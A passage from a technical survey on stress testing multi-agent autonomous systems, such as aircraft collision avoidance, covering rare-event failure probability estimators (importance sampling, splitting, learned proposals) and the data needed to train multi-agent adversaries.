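Avoidance can also create new conflicts. A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict lengthens the flight, and the aircraft may run into another conflict on the way. If each conflict causes *r* further conflicts on average, those cause *r*² more, and so on. Each original conflict then leads to a total of

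1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

conflicts, as long as *r* is below 1. In the model of Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018), in *CAMDA*, which builds on earlier work by Jardin, *r* is the extra distance flown per manoeuvre times the number of conflicts per mile. The number of conflicts per mile is proportional to the density of traffic, so *r* equals the density divided by some critical density. At half the critical density, each original conflict leads to one more on average, and at 90% it leads to nine more. At the critical density the sum is infinite, and the aircraft would go on manoeuvring without ever reaching their destinations.

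In simulations with 8 to 80 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, this formula fitted the growth in extra conflicts well. The critical density is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. Above about 40 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, the aircraft met more conflicts per mile than the model assumes, possibly because the chain reactions were concentrated in certain areas. When aircraft could avoid each other only by climbing or descending, the critical density was a third of what it was for turns and speed changes, because traffic is more tightly packed vertically.

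These chain reactions increase the number of conflicts that the avoidance system has to resolve. If the system mishandles a fixed share of conflicts, failures increase in proportion. They increase faster if the system mishandles a larger share when several conflicts occur at once.

Caution lowers *p* and chain reactions can raise it, so researchers have to measure each system to learn whether adding agents brings the first failure sooner or later. They have done this with two and five cars and with drone swarms, where larger swarms failed more often.

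### Any failure or a particular failure

The time to a first failure depends mostly on the most likely kind of failure, which can change as agents are added. Suppose that any pair can fail with probability one in a million, and that the system also fails if all *n* agents deviate, each with probability 0.01. With two agents, the first failure takes about 9,900 runs and almost always occurs because both deviate. With three agents, it takes 250,000 runs, and three in four failures are pair failures. With eight it takes about 36,000 runs and with thirty about 2,300, and almost all the failures are pair failures. The first failure therefore comes later at first and then sooner, so comparing only two and three agents would show the opposite trend from comparing eight and thirty. The wait for a failure in which all the agents deviate rises throughout, from 10,000 runs with two agents to 10⁶⁰ with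 thirty.

A less extreme failure can also remain hidden. Suppose thirty agents have the same pair failures, and one trio can also cause a failure with probability one in a million per run. The trio's failure takes a million runs to appear on average, and the tester sees about 435 pair failures in that time. A tester who examined the first hundred failures would have only about a one in five chance of finding the trio's among them.

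Even if all failures involve pairs, finding one failure may not tell the tester about the others. If the thirty agents run the same software, one pair's failure may reveal the fault in all of them. If they run different software, the tester may want to see each pair fail at least once. This takes 1,000,000 runs for two agents but about 6.7 million for thirty, although the first failure among the thirty comes after only 2,300 runs.

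Easy failures can also make harder ones take longer to find if each run stops at the first failure. If 99% of runs end early because two cars collide, only 1% last long enough for a failure that develops later, so finding it takes 100 times as many runs on average. The tester can let the run continue after a failure, which makes sense for a near mid-air collision but less sense for a crash that would have removed the agents from traffic. The tester can also fix the fault behind the easy failure, or stop counting that kind of failure, and search again.

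Guided search can make this problem worse. Adaptive stress testing favours likely failures, so a learner that has found an easy one gains little reward from exploring a harder one. Adding agents creates more easy failures for the search to converge on.

To track the harder failures, a tester can replay each failure to find its interaction order, and record a separate waiting time for each order. In the example with the trio, the waiting time would be about 2,300 runs for a failure between two agents and 1,000,000 for the one that needs three.

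## How many runs do rare-event estimators need as more agents are disturbed?

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability *p* is plain Monte Carlo, in which the tester samples *N* runs from the nominal distribution and takes the share that fail. The outcome of one run has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average over *N* runs has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Taking the square root and dividing by *p* gives the relative error:

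*d* = √((1 − *p*)/(*Np*)).

Solving for *N* gives (1 − *p*)/(*p d*²), or about 1/(*p d*²) runs when failures are rare. If *p* is one in a million and the tester wants an error of 10%, *N* is about 100 million. About 100 of those runs fail, and a 10% error takes about 100 failures whatever the value of *p*.

Random testing takes 1/*p* runs on average to find its first failure, where *p* is the probability that a run fails, and 100 times as many to estimate *p* with an error of 10%. The number of agents affects these counts only through *p*.

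### Importance sampling and the exp(*D*) rule

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a distribution *Q* that makes failures more likely and gives each failing run *x* the weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where *P* is the nominal distribution. The estimate of the failure probability *p* is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs *N*. If a pilot dives with probability 0.01 in ordinary operation and *Q* raises this to 0.5, a failing run with the dive counts as 0.02 of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any *Q* that can produce every failing run.

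The ideal choice of *Q* is the failure distribution, *F*, which is the nominal distribution restricted to failing runs and scaled up by 1/*p* so that it sums to one. Every run then has weight *p*, and a single run gives the exact answer. But nobody can write down *F* without already knowing *p*, so testers approximate it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the approximation is from *F*:

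*D* = average of log(*F*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over runs *x* drawn from *F*.

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if *Q* rarely produces runs that are common among the failures.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that about exp(*D*) runs are necessary and sufficient to estimate *p* with small relative error. The result is sharp only if log(*F*/*Q*) stays near its average. If this logarithm typically varies by *s*, the theorem leaves the number of runs uncertain by a factor of roughly exp(*s*) or more in either direction. With far fewer than exp(*D*) runs, the estimate is usually too low because the runs that contribute most of the total weight have not appeared.

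Now suppose that the disturbances of *m* agents are independent of each other in both *F* and *Q*. The ratio *F*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is then a product of *m* ratios, one per agent. Its logarithm is a sum, so the divergences add up:

*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *Dₘ*.

If each of *m* agents contributes the same amount *D*₁ to *D*, the number of runs needed is about exp(*mD*₁), which grows exponentially with *m*. Even a fairly good approximation becomes useless with enough agents. Suppose that in failing runs each pilot climbs with probability 0.5 at each of 50 steps, but *Q* sets this probability to 0.3. Each step contributes 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087 to *D*, so each pilot contributes about 4.4. The estimate takes about 78 runs with one pilot, 6,100 with two, 37 million with four and 8.5 × 10¹⁸ with ten.

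These figures are rough, because with four pilots log(*F*/*Q*) typically varies by about 6, a factor of 400. But this variation grows only with the square root of *m*, while *D* grows in proportion to *m*, so the number of runs needed still grows exponentially. Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that choosing the sample size from the variance of the weights, as is usual, can lead to far more runs than necessary. In this example, it would give the square of each figure.

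Researchers meet the same problem when they use data gathered under one decision rule to predict how another would perform. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) notes that with independent agents, the overall weight is the product of the individual agents' weights, so its variance is extremely high when there are many agents. The weights also multiply across time steps. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a lower bound on the variance that, under some additional assumptions, grows exponentially with the length of the run.

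### Why bystanders need not add to the cost

The exponential comes from the mismatch between *Q* and *F*, and disturbing more agents does not have to increase that mismatch. Take plain Monte Carlo, where *Q* is the nominal distribution itself. A failing run has probability *P*(*x*) under *Q* and *P*(*x*)/*p* under *F*. The ratio is 1/*p* for every failing run, so

*D* = log(1/*p*), and exp(*D*) = 1/*p*.

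This agrees with the Monte Carlo formula, apart from the factor 1/*d*² for the desired accuracy. If a failure requires *k* particular agents to deviate, each with probability *e*, then *p* = *eᵏ* and *D* = *k* log(1/*e*). The other agents behave the same way in failing runs as in ordinary ones, so they add nothing to *D*. With *k* = 2 and *e* = 0.01, exp(*D*) is 10,000 whether the simulation disturbs two pilots or thirty. If all *m* agents have to deviate, *D* is *m* log(1/*e*), and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with *m*.

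A careless sampler can lose this advantage. Suppose that two particular pilots out of thirty have to deviate, and compare several choices of *Q*:

| Sampling distribution | Runs, about exp(*D*) |
|---|---|
| Nominal, every pilot deviates with probability 0.01 | 10,000 |
| The two pilots that matter raised to 0.5, the rest nominal | 4 |
| All thirty pilots raised to 0.5 | 220 million |
| All thirty pilots raised to 0.076 | 660 |
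| One random pair forced to deviate in each run, the rest nominal | 435 |

Raising all thirty pilots' probability of deviating to 0.5 is far worse than not using importance sampling. In about three-quarters of real failures, the other 28 pilots don't deviate, but this sampler produces such a failure only about once in a billion runs. Most of the failures it finds include about a dozen unnecessary deviations and have almost no importance weight.

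The last two rows are for a tester who doesn't know which pilots matter. If all pilots get the same probability of deviating, 0.076 is the best choice, and an average of between two and three pilots deviate per run. Forcing a random pair to deviate takes at most one run per pair on average, so the number of runs grows with the square of *m*, as does the number of joint disturbances when at most two agents may deviate. Reaching an error of 10% multiplies every figure in the table by up to about 100.

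### Weight collapse and effective dimension

Statisticians studied the same exponential growth in particle filters, which weather forecasters and others use to combine simulations with measurements. A particle filter simulates many possible states of the atmosphere, then weights each state by how well it fits each new measurement. This is importance sampling with the forecast as *Q*.

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated such a filter with 10, 50 and 100 variables. They increased the number of samples as the 2.5th power of the number of variables, from 316 to 17,676 and then 100,000. The largest weight still moved towards one, so the estimate came to depend almost entirely on a single sample. When they replaced the normal distribution of measurement errors with a much heavier-tailed one, this collapse was slower but still occurred. They also proved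 that for normal distributions the largest weight tends to one unless the number of samples grows at least exponentially with the cube root of the number of variables.

Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) strengthened this result in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*. They proved that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the number of variables itself if all the variables matter about equally. They also showed that the collapse depends on an effective dimension, which is the variance of the forecast relative to the measurement error, summed over the independent directions in which the state can vary. A direction in which the samples hardly differ, compared with the error, barely affects the weights and adds almost nothing to the sum. If the sum stays finite as the number of variables grows without limit, the weights do not collapse. If the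 *j*-th direction contributes 1/*j*, the sum does keep growing, but it is only about 14 for a million directions.

The proof covers normal distributions, though Bickel and colleagues conjecture that similar reweighting schemes behave the same way. The analogous quantity for a failure search is how much each agent adds to *D*. Suppose the nearest aircraft adds 2 and the *j*-th nearest adds 2/*j*, because distant aircraft matter less to the failure. *D* is then about 8 for thirty aircraft, and the estimate takes about 3,000 runs. The number of runs grows with about the square of the number of aircraft. If each of the thirty aircraft added 2 instead, the estimate would take about 10²⁶ runs.

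### Splitting

The splitting method always samples from the nominal dynamics, but puts most of its effort into the runs that come closest to failure. It breaks the small failure probability into a product of larger probabilities, each of which is easy to estimate by itself. For example, if a run must pass six levels of danger to fail, and has a one in ten chance of passing each level it reaches, the failure probability is one in a million.

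The adaptive version, which Cérou, Martel and Rousset (2022), in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting*, analyse, chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Simulate *N* runs, and record how close to failure each one came.
2. Discard the run that stayed farthest from failure, and note its closest approach.
3. Pick one of the other runs at random, copy it up to the moment when it first came that close, and continue the copy with fresh random disturbances.
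4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all *N* runs end in failure.

Each round removes one of the *N* runs, so after *J* rounds the estimate of the failure probability *p* is (1 − 1/*N*)ᴶ. With 1,000 runs and a *p* of one in a million, the method takes about 13,800 rounds. The simulator must be able to resume a run from the middle. If the tester can't access its state, as with the ACAS X prototype, the tester has to replay the run from the start with the same random seeds.

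Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, calculated the cost on the assumption that every replacement is an independent draw from all the runs that come at least as close to failure as the discarded one. Write *L* for log(1/*p*). For large *N* the relative error is √(*L*/*N*), so an error of *d* takes *L*/*d*² copies. Each copy needs about 1 + *L* simulations, counting its replacements. Leaving aside the time for sorting, the total is

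*L*(*L* + 1)/*d*².

For *p* = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10%, *L* is 13.8, and the total is about 20,000 simulations, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo. The advantage grows with the number of agents that must deviate. If all *m* agents must deviate, each with probability 0.01, *L* is 4.6*m* and the number of simulations grows with the square of *m*. Ten agents take about 220,000 simulations and thirty take 1.9 million, compared with 10²² and 10⁶² for plain Monte Carlo.

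A related result suggests that quadratic growth also occurs outside this calculation. In *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions*, Beskos, Crisan and Jasra (2011) studied a method that moves samples from an easy distribution to a difficult one through a series of intermediate distributions. Under their assumptions, the method keeps the weights stable with computation proportional to the square of the number of dimensions, whereas a single step of importance sampling needs exponentially many samples. Bickel and colleagues had conjectured that the method would need too many intermediate steps to be practical.

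### Measuring closeness to failure

Estimators can use so few runs only if they have a good measure of how close a run is to failure. The ideal measure is the probability that a run will end in failure from its current state, but at the start of a run that probability is *p*, the quantity being estimated. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this measure is hard to compute for language models. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or word fragments. A text can therefore continue in about 10⁴⁷ ways over the next ten tokens, and the exact measure is a sum over all of them.

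In splitting, testers score each simulated state with a substitute for its chance of failure, such as the distance between aircraft. Cérou and colleagues describe the choice of this measure as the method's main bottleneck. If the measure gives the same score to states with very different chances of failure, most of the estimate can come from a few simulation copies that happened to reach a dangerous state.

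This problem could become worse with many agents. Adding aircraft, for example, adds harmless close passes, which get the same score as dangerous ones if the measure is the smallest distance between any two aircraft. Suppose there are thirty aircraft, and that among runs in which two come within a mile of each other, one in 10,000 also has a third aircraft blocking the escape route. A collision follows with probability 0.01 in the blocked runs and 10⁻⁷ in the others, where the avoidance software has plenty of room. The blocked runs account for 91% of all collisions, but with 1,000 copies at this level, there is a 90% chance that none is blocked, and the estimate is then 11 times too low. If one is blocked, the estimate is about 9 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who repeats the procedure five times is more likely than not to get five estimates that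 agree with each other and are all far too low.

In the older version of splitting, the tester fixes the levels and the number of copies per split in advance, and a bad measure can also make the total number of copies grow exponentially. If a run has an even chance of reaching the next level and splits into ten copies when it does, the total grows fivefold per level, to about 15,600 after six levels. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, proved exactly when this growth occurs. Roughly, to avoid it, the number of copies a run produces on the way from one state to another must not exceed one over the probability of getting there. This has to hold between any two states, so one easy route through many levels is enough to violate it. They also note that splitting has an advantage over importance sampling because its weights cannot exceed one. In importance sampling,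 a run that *Q* almost never produces can have an enormous weight, and the tester may see no sign of trouble until one occurs.

Researchers have applied splitting to encounters of two and eight aircraft.

### Learned sampling distributions

A tester can also learn *Q* from simulations rather than choose it by hand. This is easiest when a few numbers describe the whole test. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a runway detector whose inputs were the aircraft's distance and glide slope angle. With two inputs, a statistical model could map where the detector failed, and the tester could then sample from the model instead of the simulator.

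Long runs have hundreds of inputs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) compares two kinds of *Q*, both mixtures of eight normal distributions, on problems with 40 to 202 inputs. The standard kind describes how every input varies with every other, which takes about 164,000 numbers for 202 inputs. Training fitted these numbers to about 2,000 runs per round, and the resulting estimates missed more than 99% of the failure probability on every problem. The other kind lets each distribution vary freely in only eight directions, and its average estimate was within 3% of the true value on the four problems with up to 200 inputs.

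The fifth problem was the most realistic, an F-16 fighter whose software has to pull it out of a dive despite sensor errors. Here the better method's average estimate was 49% too low after 69,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo, which uses no importance sampling, would have done better. The failure probability was about 6 in 10,000, so the same number of runs would have produced about 42 failures, for an error of about 15%. The method had learned the failures in the other four problems, which were a mathematical test function and a simple oscillator, each in two sizes.

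Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, had a neural network choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the current state of the simulation. The network only has to learn what to do in a single step, so its size does not grow with the length of the run. They gave it 50,000 runs per estimate, including those it learned from, and repeated each test ten times:

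| System | Random inputs per run | Failure probability | Average error, learned | Average error, plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 81% |
| Car and pedestrian | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% | 28% |
| Two aircraft | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% | 54% |
| F-16 in a dive | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% | 74% |

Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 1.9 million runs, or 37 times as many, to reach an error of 9% on the F-16. The smallest errors in the table are uncertain because the reference values are themselves estimates from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contain only about 200 failures, so the reference value could easily be off by 7%.

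These tests disturbed at most one pedestrian or one other aircraft, and their large numbers of inputs come from long runs and sensor errors. Thirty pilots with one input each over 40 steps would also have 1,200 inputs, but the network would have to take in the states of all thirty aircraft and learn which ones matter at each moment. Any errors would also add up in *D* over both agents and steps. According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic for self-driving cars, methods that search for failures often scale poorly when a scenario has many moving agents, and methods that estimate rare events commonly rely on simplified traffic models.

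A large number of inputs does not by itself make a rare event hard to estimate. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as small as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ for a random process with 4,000 inputs, using 100,000 runs per estimate. They started from a classical method that moves the centre of *Q* to the most likely failure. They showed that the number of runs this method needs grows only with the square root of log(1/*p*), and that their refinements remove even this growth. However, the methods require a smooth system, its derivatives, and a single most likely failure that dominates all others. Thirty similar aircraft may not meet the last requirement, because any of 435 pairs could collide and no one collision need be much likelier than the rest.

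When there are several kinds of failure, *Q* may learn some and miss the others. In Kruse and colleagues' F-16 test, the standard mixtures produced only stalls and no crashes into the ground. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several neural samplers together and reward them for differing from one another, so that they spread across the kinds of failure. The tester does not need to know in advance how many kinds there are.

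Yang and colleagues learned sampling distributions for language models by adjusting a model's weights to make it produce a rare output more often, then corrected for the change with importance sampling. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of output, some as rare as one in a billion. For outputs that contain a particular token with probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, even with training included. The estimates were still coarse, since with 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average.

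In these tests, one model answered a fixed prompt. The weight of an output is a product over all its tokens, so small errors already build up over a long text. If ten models exchanged messages and the tester adjusted all of them, the weight would be a product over the tokens written by all ten.

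## Can an adversary that controls many agents be trained without exponential data?

An adversary here is the set of policies that choose the disturbances for all *m* agents the search controls. The tester trains it on simulated runs, and the amount of data needed depends on what the tester expects of it. For some known methods, the data needed grows slowly with the number of agents. But these methods guarantee only that no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, so they can miss a failure that needs several agents to change together.

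Most of the theory treats the agents as players in a Markov game. The system under test is part of the simulator, not a player. The simulator has *S* states, and a run lasts *T* steps. At each step, agent *i* picks one of *Aᵢ* options and earns a reward between 0 and 1. The players' rewards may conflict, but a tester can give all the disturbed agents the same reward, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the run stops at the first failure, a policy's average total reward is the probability that it causes a failure.

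### The curse of multiple agents

The most direct way to learn such a game is to try everything. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that tests every joint action in every state at every step, records which states follow, and then solves the recorded game as if it were the real one. There are *S* × *T* × *A₁A₂…Aₘ* combinations to test, and each takes about *T*³/*ε*² samples, where *ε* is the error in total reward that the tester accepts. The total is

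*S* *T*⁴ · *A₁A₂…Aₘ* / *ε*² samples.

A sample is one simulated time step. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, as do the other bounds below.

The product is the number of joint disturbances, so the data requirement grows as fast as that number. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, attribute this "curse of multiple agents" to learners that estimate a full model of the game or a value for every joint action. Both take exponentially many numbers to write down, so a learner can avoid the curse only if it builds neither.

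### V-learning

In V-learning, the method of Jin and colleagues, each agent learns separately and ignores what the others chose. For every state and time step, it stores an estimate *V* of the reward still to come, a count *N* of its visits, and a probability for each of its own options. The probabilities start out equal. At each step of a run, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an option from its probabilities, then observes its reward *r* and the next state.
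2. It replaces *V* with (1 − *α*)*V* + *α*(*r* + *V′* + *β*). Here *V′* is the estimate for the next state, *α* is (*T* + 1)/(*T* + *N*), and *β* is a bonus that shrinks with more visits, so that unfamiliar states look attractive.
3. It adjusts the probabilities of its options according to how well the chosen one did.

The third step uses an adversarial bandit algorithm, which learns only from the results of the options it chooses and works even if an opponent sets the rewards. This matters because the other agents are also learning, so the rewards for each option can change. Over many rounds, the algorithm guarantees that the agent earns nearly as much as it would have by always playing its single best option. The average shortfall, called regret, shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*Aᵢ*/*N*), where *Aᵢ* is the number of options the agent has and *N* is the number of rounds, so it doesn't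 depend on how many options the other agents have.

If every agent has low regret, the group has reached an approximate equilibrium. Suppose the agents play a single-step game for many rounds, and we then pick one round at random and draw its joint choice. An agent that ignored the draw and always played the same option would gain, on average, no more than its regret, which is close to zero. The draw is therefore approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a way of drawing joint choices such that no agent gains by ignoring the draw and following its own policy. In an *ε*-approximate equilibrium, no agent gains more than *ε* by doing so. A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to choose independently of each other.

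Jin and colleagues extend this argument to games with many steps. After training, all the agents receive the same random seed, which tells them which of their past policies to replay together. They reach an *ε*-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after about

*S* *T*⁵ · max *Aᵢ* / *ε*² runs,

where max *Aᵢ* is the largest number of options that any one agent has. Each run has *T* steps, so this is *S* *T*⁶ · max *Aᵢ* / *ε*² samples. The number of agents affects the bound only through a logarithm.

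### Q-FTRL

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) presents Q-FTRL, a method that needs less data for long runs but assumes a simulator that can start from any state at any time step. Q-FTRL works backwards from the last step of the run, so when it reaches a step it already has rough estimates of what the later steps are worth.

For each time step, the method runs many rounds. In each round, it goes through the agents one at a time and tests every option in every state. To test an option, it places the simulator in the state, makes the agent take the option, draws the other agents' choices from their current policies, and simulates one step. Each agent then shifts its probabilities towards the options with higher estimated rewards. The method therefore tests each option only against choices the other agents currently tend to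 make, rather than against every possible combination. For thirty agents with seven options each, a round takes 210 samples per state, while testing every combination of the agents' options once would take 2.3 × 10²⁵.

About *T*³/*ε*² rounds per time step are enough for an *ε*-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which gives a total of

*S* *T*⁴ · (*A₁* + *A₂* + … + *Aₘ*) / *ε*² samples.

### How good the bounds are

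Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound. In the worst case, no method can find an approximate equilibrium with fewer than about *S* *T*⁴ · max *Aᵢ* / *ε*² samples, even with a simulator that starts from any state. The table divides each method's bound by this one, for runs of 50 steps and seven options per agent:

| Method | Simulator must allow | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
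| Testing every joint action | Starting from any state | 343 | 40 million | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| V-learning | Whole runs only | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Q-FTRL | Starting from any state | 4 | 10 | 30 |

As of November 2026, no method matches the lower bound for every number of agents. Q-FTRL's bound contains the sum of the option counts instead of the largest, and V-learning's bound has an extra factor of *T*². Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is correct and that a better method could reach it. This gap is minor for failure search because neither method's bound is exponential in the number of options. For small groups, the exponential method can have the better bound. With these numbers, V-learning's bound is smaller only with six or more agents.

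The number of states, *S*, is a more serious problem. All the bounds are proportional to *S*, which usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of thirty aircraft can be in one of 100 positions, there are 10⁶⁰ states. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that replace *S* with the number of features in a linear description of the game. One of them needs about *d*⁴*T*⁶ · (max *Aᵢ*)⁵ / *ε*² samples for *d* features. These theorems assume such a description exists, and a tester would have to find one for thirty interacting aircraft.

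A bound with no exponential term can still be very large. With 1,000 states, 50 steps, thirty agents with seven options each, and an *ε* of 0.1, Q-FTRL's formula gives 1.3 × 10¹⁴ samples before constant factors. The guarantee covers even the hardest games, which can give a reward at every step, so a search that gives a reward only once per run may need far fewer samples.

Both methods also require access to the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues tested an ACAS X prototype whose state was hidden, so neither method would apply to it directly. A tester could use the list of past disturbances in place of the state, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with both the number of agents and the number of steps.

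Theorists have recently extended these results to agents that plan for an inaccurate simulator. In such a "robust" game, each agent judges a policy by its worst result over all simulators within some distance *ρ* of the given one. A tester might want this so that the failures found do not depend on small errors in the simulator. The extension is difficult because the worst case is not an average, so a single simulated step no longer gives an unbiased estimate of what an option is worth. Shi and colleagues avoided the product of option counts by changing how the game defines the possible errors. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the standard definition and simulated each drawn joint action several times, using the same batch of results for every agent. If *ρ* is the same for all agents, this takes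 about

*S* *T*⁵ *D*⁴ · max *Aᵢ* / *ε*⁴ samples,

where *D* is the smaller of *T* and 1/*ρ*. The powers are higher than in the earlier bound for this kind of game, which contains the product. With 50 steps, seven options, *ρ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.1, Wang's bound is the smaller one only from eleven agents upwards. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends robust methods to very large state spaces, again with a linear description.

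### What an equilibrium guarantees to a tester

An equilibrium still gives the tester a lower bound on the probability of failure. Suppose one agent has a policy that causes a failure with probability *q* whatever the other disturbed agents do. At an *ε*-approximate equilibrium, that agent could gain at most *ε* by switching to this policy, so the equilibrium causes failures with probability at least *q* − *ε*. If one pilot can always force a collision, V-learning and Q-FTRL will produce an adversary that nearly always causes one.

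The condition "whatever the others do" is stricter than an interaction order of *k* = 1. A pilot may be able to cause a collision alone while everyone else flies normally, but not if another disturbed pilot is in the way. The second pilot can keep blocking the first in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone.

Asking for a Nash equilibrium would not solve this, because the blocked collision can be a Nash equilibrium too. A Nash equilibrium can also be much harder to find. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, cite a proof that for some games the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if the game has only one step. Foster and colleagues show that this can happen with just two options per agent. These results concern agents with different rewards. If all the agents share a reward, as they can in failure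 search, the game is a Markov potential game, and Shi and colleagues list a method that finds a Nash equilibrium in such games without exponentially many samples.

### A failure that needs every agent

The limits of an equilibrium are clearest in a game where a failure occurs only if all *m* agents deviate. Each agent can either deviate or carry on as normal. The reward is 1 if they all deviate and 0 otherwise.

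If none of the agents deviates, the reward is 0. It is still 0 if only one deviates, because the others have not. No agent can gain by changing alone, so this is an exact equilibrium, both Nash and coarse correlated, in which the adversary never causes a failure. If all the agents deviate, that is also an equilibrium, and it causes a failure every time. A method guaranteed to find an equilibrium may return either.

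*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives a two-agent example in which the difference between an equilibrium and the best joint policy can be arbitrarily large. The paper's learning rules lead to the best joint policy in such games, but in the worst case they also need exponential data.

V-learning and Q-FTRL start with equal probabilities, so at first each agent deviates half the time. With ten agents, all of them deviate together about once in 1,000 runs, so the algorithms would soon have a reward to learn from. With thirty, it happens about once in a billion runs, and until then every reward is 0. If one of the thirty agents deviated every time while the others kept choosing at random, the chance of failure would rise by less than one in a billion. The agents therefore start at an *ε*-approximate equilibrium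 for any realistic *ε*, and the guarantee holds even though they have learned nothing. A tester could choose a smaller *ε*, but the bounds contain 1/*ε*², which would have to exceed 10¹⁸.

Penalizing unlikely disturbances, as adaptive stress testing does, makes training harder. Suppose that a run without a failure receives a penalty of 1,000, a run with a failure avoids that penalty, and each agent deviates with probability 0.01 in ordinary operation. Each agent that deviates then adds log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, to the penalty. While the others choose at random, its deviation also reduces the expected penalty by 1,000 × 2^−(*m*−1), because the failure occurs only if all *m* agents deviate. This reduction is 7.8 with eight agents and 3.9 with nine. Eight agents therefore learn to deviate more often, but nine learn to deviate less often, which makes deviating even less worthwhile for each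 of them, until none deviates. The nine agents then score about −1,000, although they would have scored about −41 if they had all deviated.

To find the best joint disturbance, the tester can treat all the agents as one agent that picks joint actions. For a single agent with *A* options, Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of about *S* *T*³*A*/*ε*² runs, and existing methods nearly match it. Here *A* is *aᵐ*, so the worst case needs about

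*S* *T*³ · *aᵐ* / *ε*² runs.

In the hard cases, as in the search for a single failing sequence, nothing distinguishes the right joint action from the others until the search tries it. Finding an adversary close to the best one therefore takes exponentially many runs in the worst case. The tester can avoid this only by settling for an adversary that no single agent can improve by changing just its own behavior.

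A tester can also take a middle course and treat two pilots as one player with 49 options. The equilibrium then also rules out any gain from a joint change by those two. If each agent has *a* options, a player that controls *g* agents has *aᵍ*. Covering every pair among thirty pilots would take 435 searches with one pair per search, which is feasible if each search is. Treating all thirty pilots as one player brings the number of options back to *a*³⁰.

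Complete knowledge of the game would not always help either. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that, for many-player games whose rules have a short description, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a total reward any better than that of the worst one. No efficient method for this exists unless P = NP. The result limits computing time, not data, and it has exceptions, including games in which each agent responds only to a summary of what the others do.

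### One policy for all agents

Testers often train one neural network that every disturbed agent uses. Each agent gives the network its own observations and receives its own disturbance. One study did this with thirty aircraft. Training is usually central, even though the agents later act separately. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a second network that estimates the value of a situation during training and may receive information about the whole simulation and all the agents' actions. Such a network does not need a separate entry for each joint action, but its estimates for untried joint actions are good only if those actions resemble ones in its training data.

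Sharing one policy among the agents saves data because every agent's experience trains it. A run with thirty disturbed aircraft produces thirty sequences of observations and actions, and the policy does not get larger when the tester adds another aircraft. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports nearly *N* times faster learning for *N* agents.

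*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares the same learning method with a shared policy and with separate policies in battles on ten maps of the video game StarCraft II. The shared policy did better on all ten, although on some easier maps both versions won nearly every battle. With ten units against eleven, the median win rate was 97% with a shared policy and 78% with separate ones. With six against eight, it was 88% and 11%. Winning battles is a different task from finding rare failures, however.

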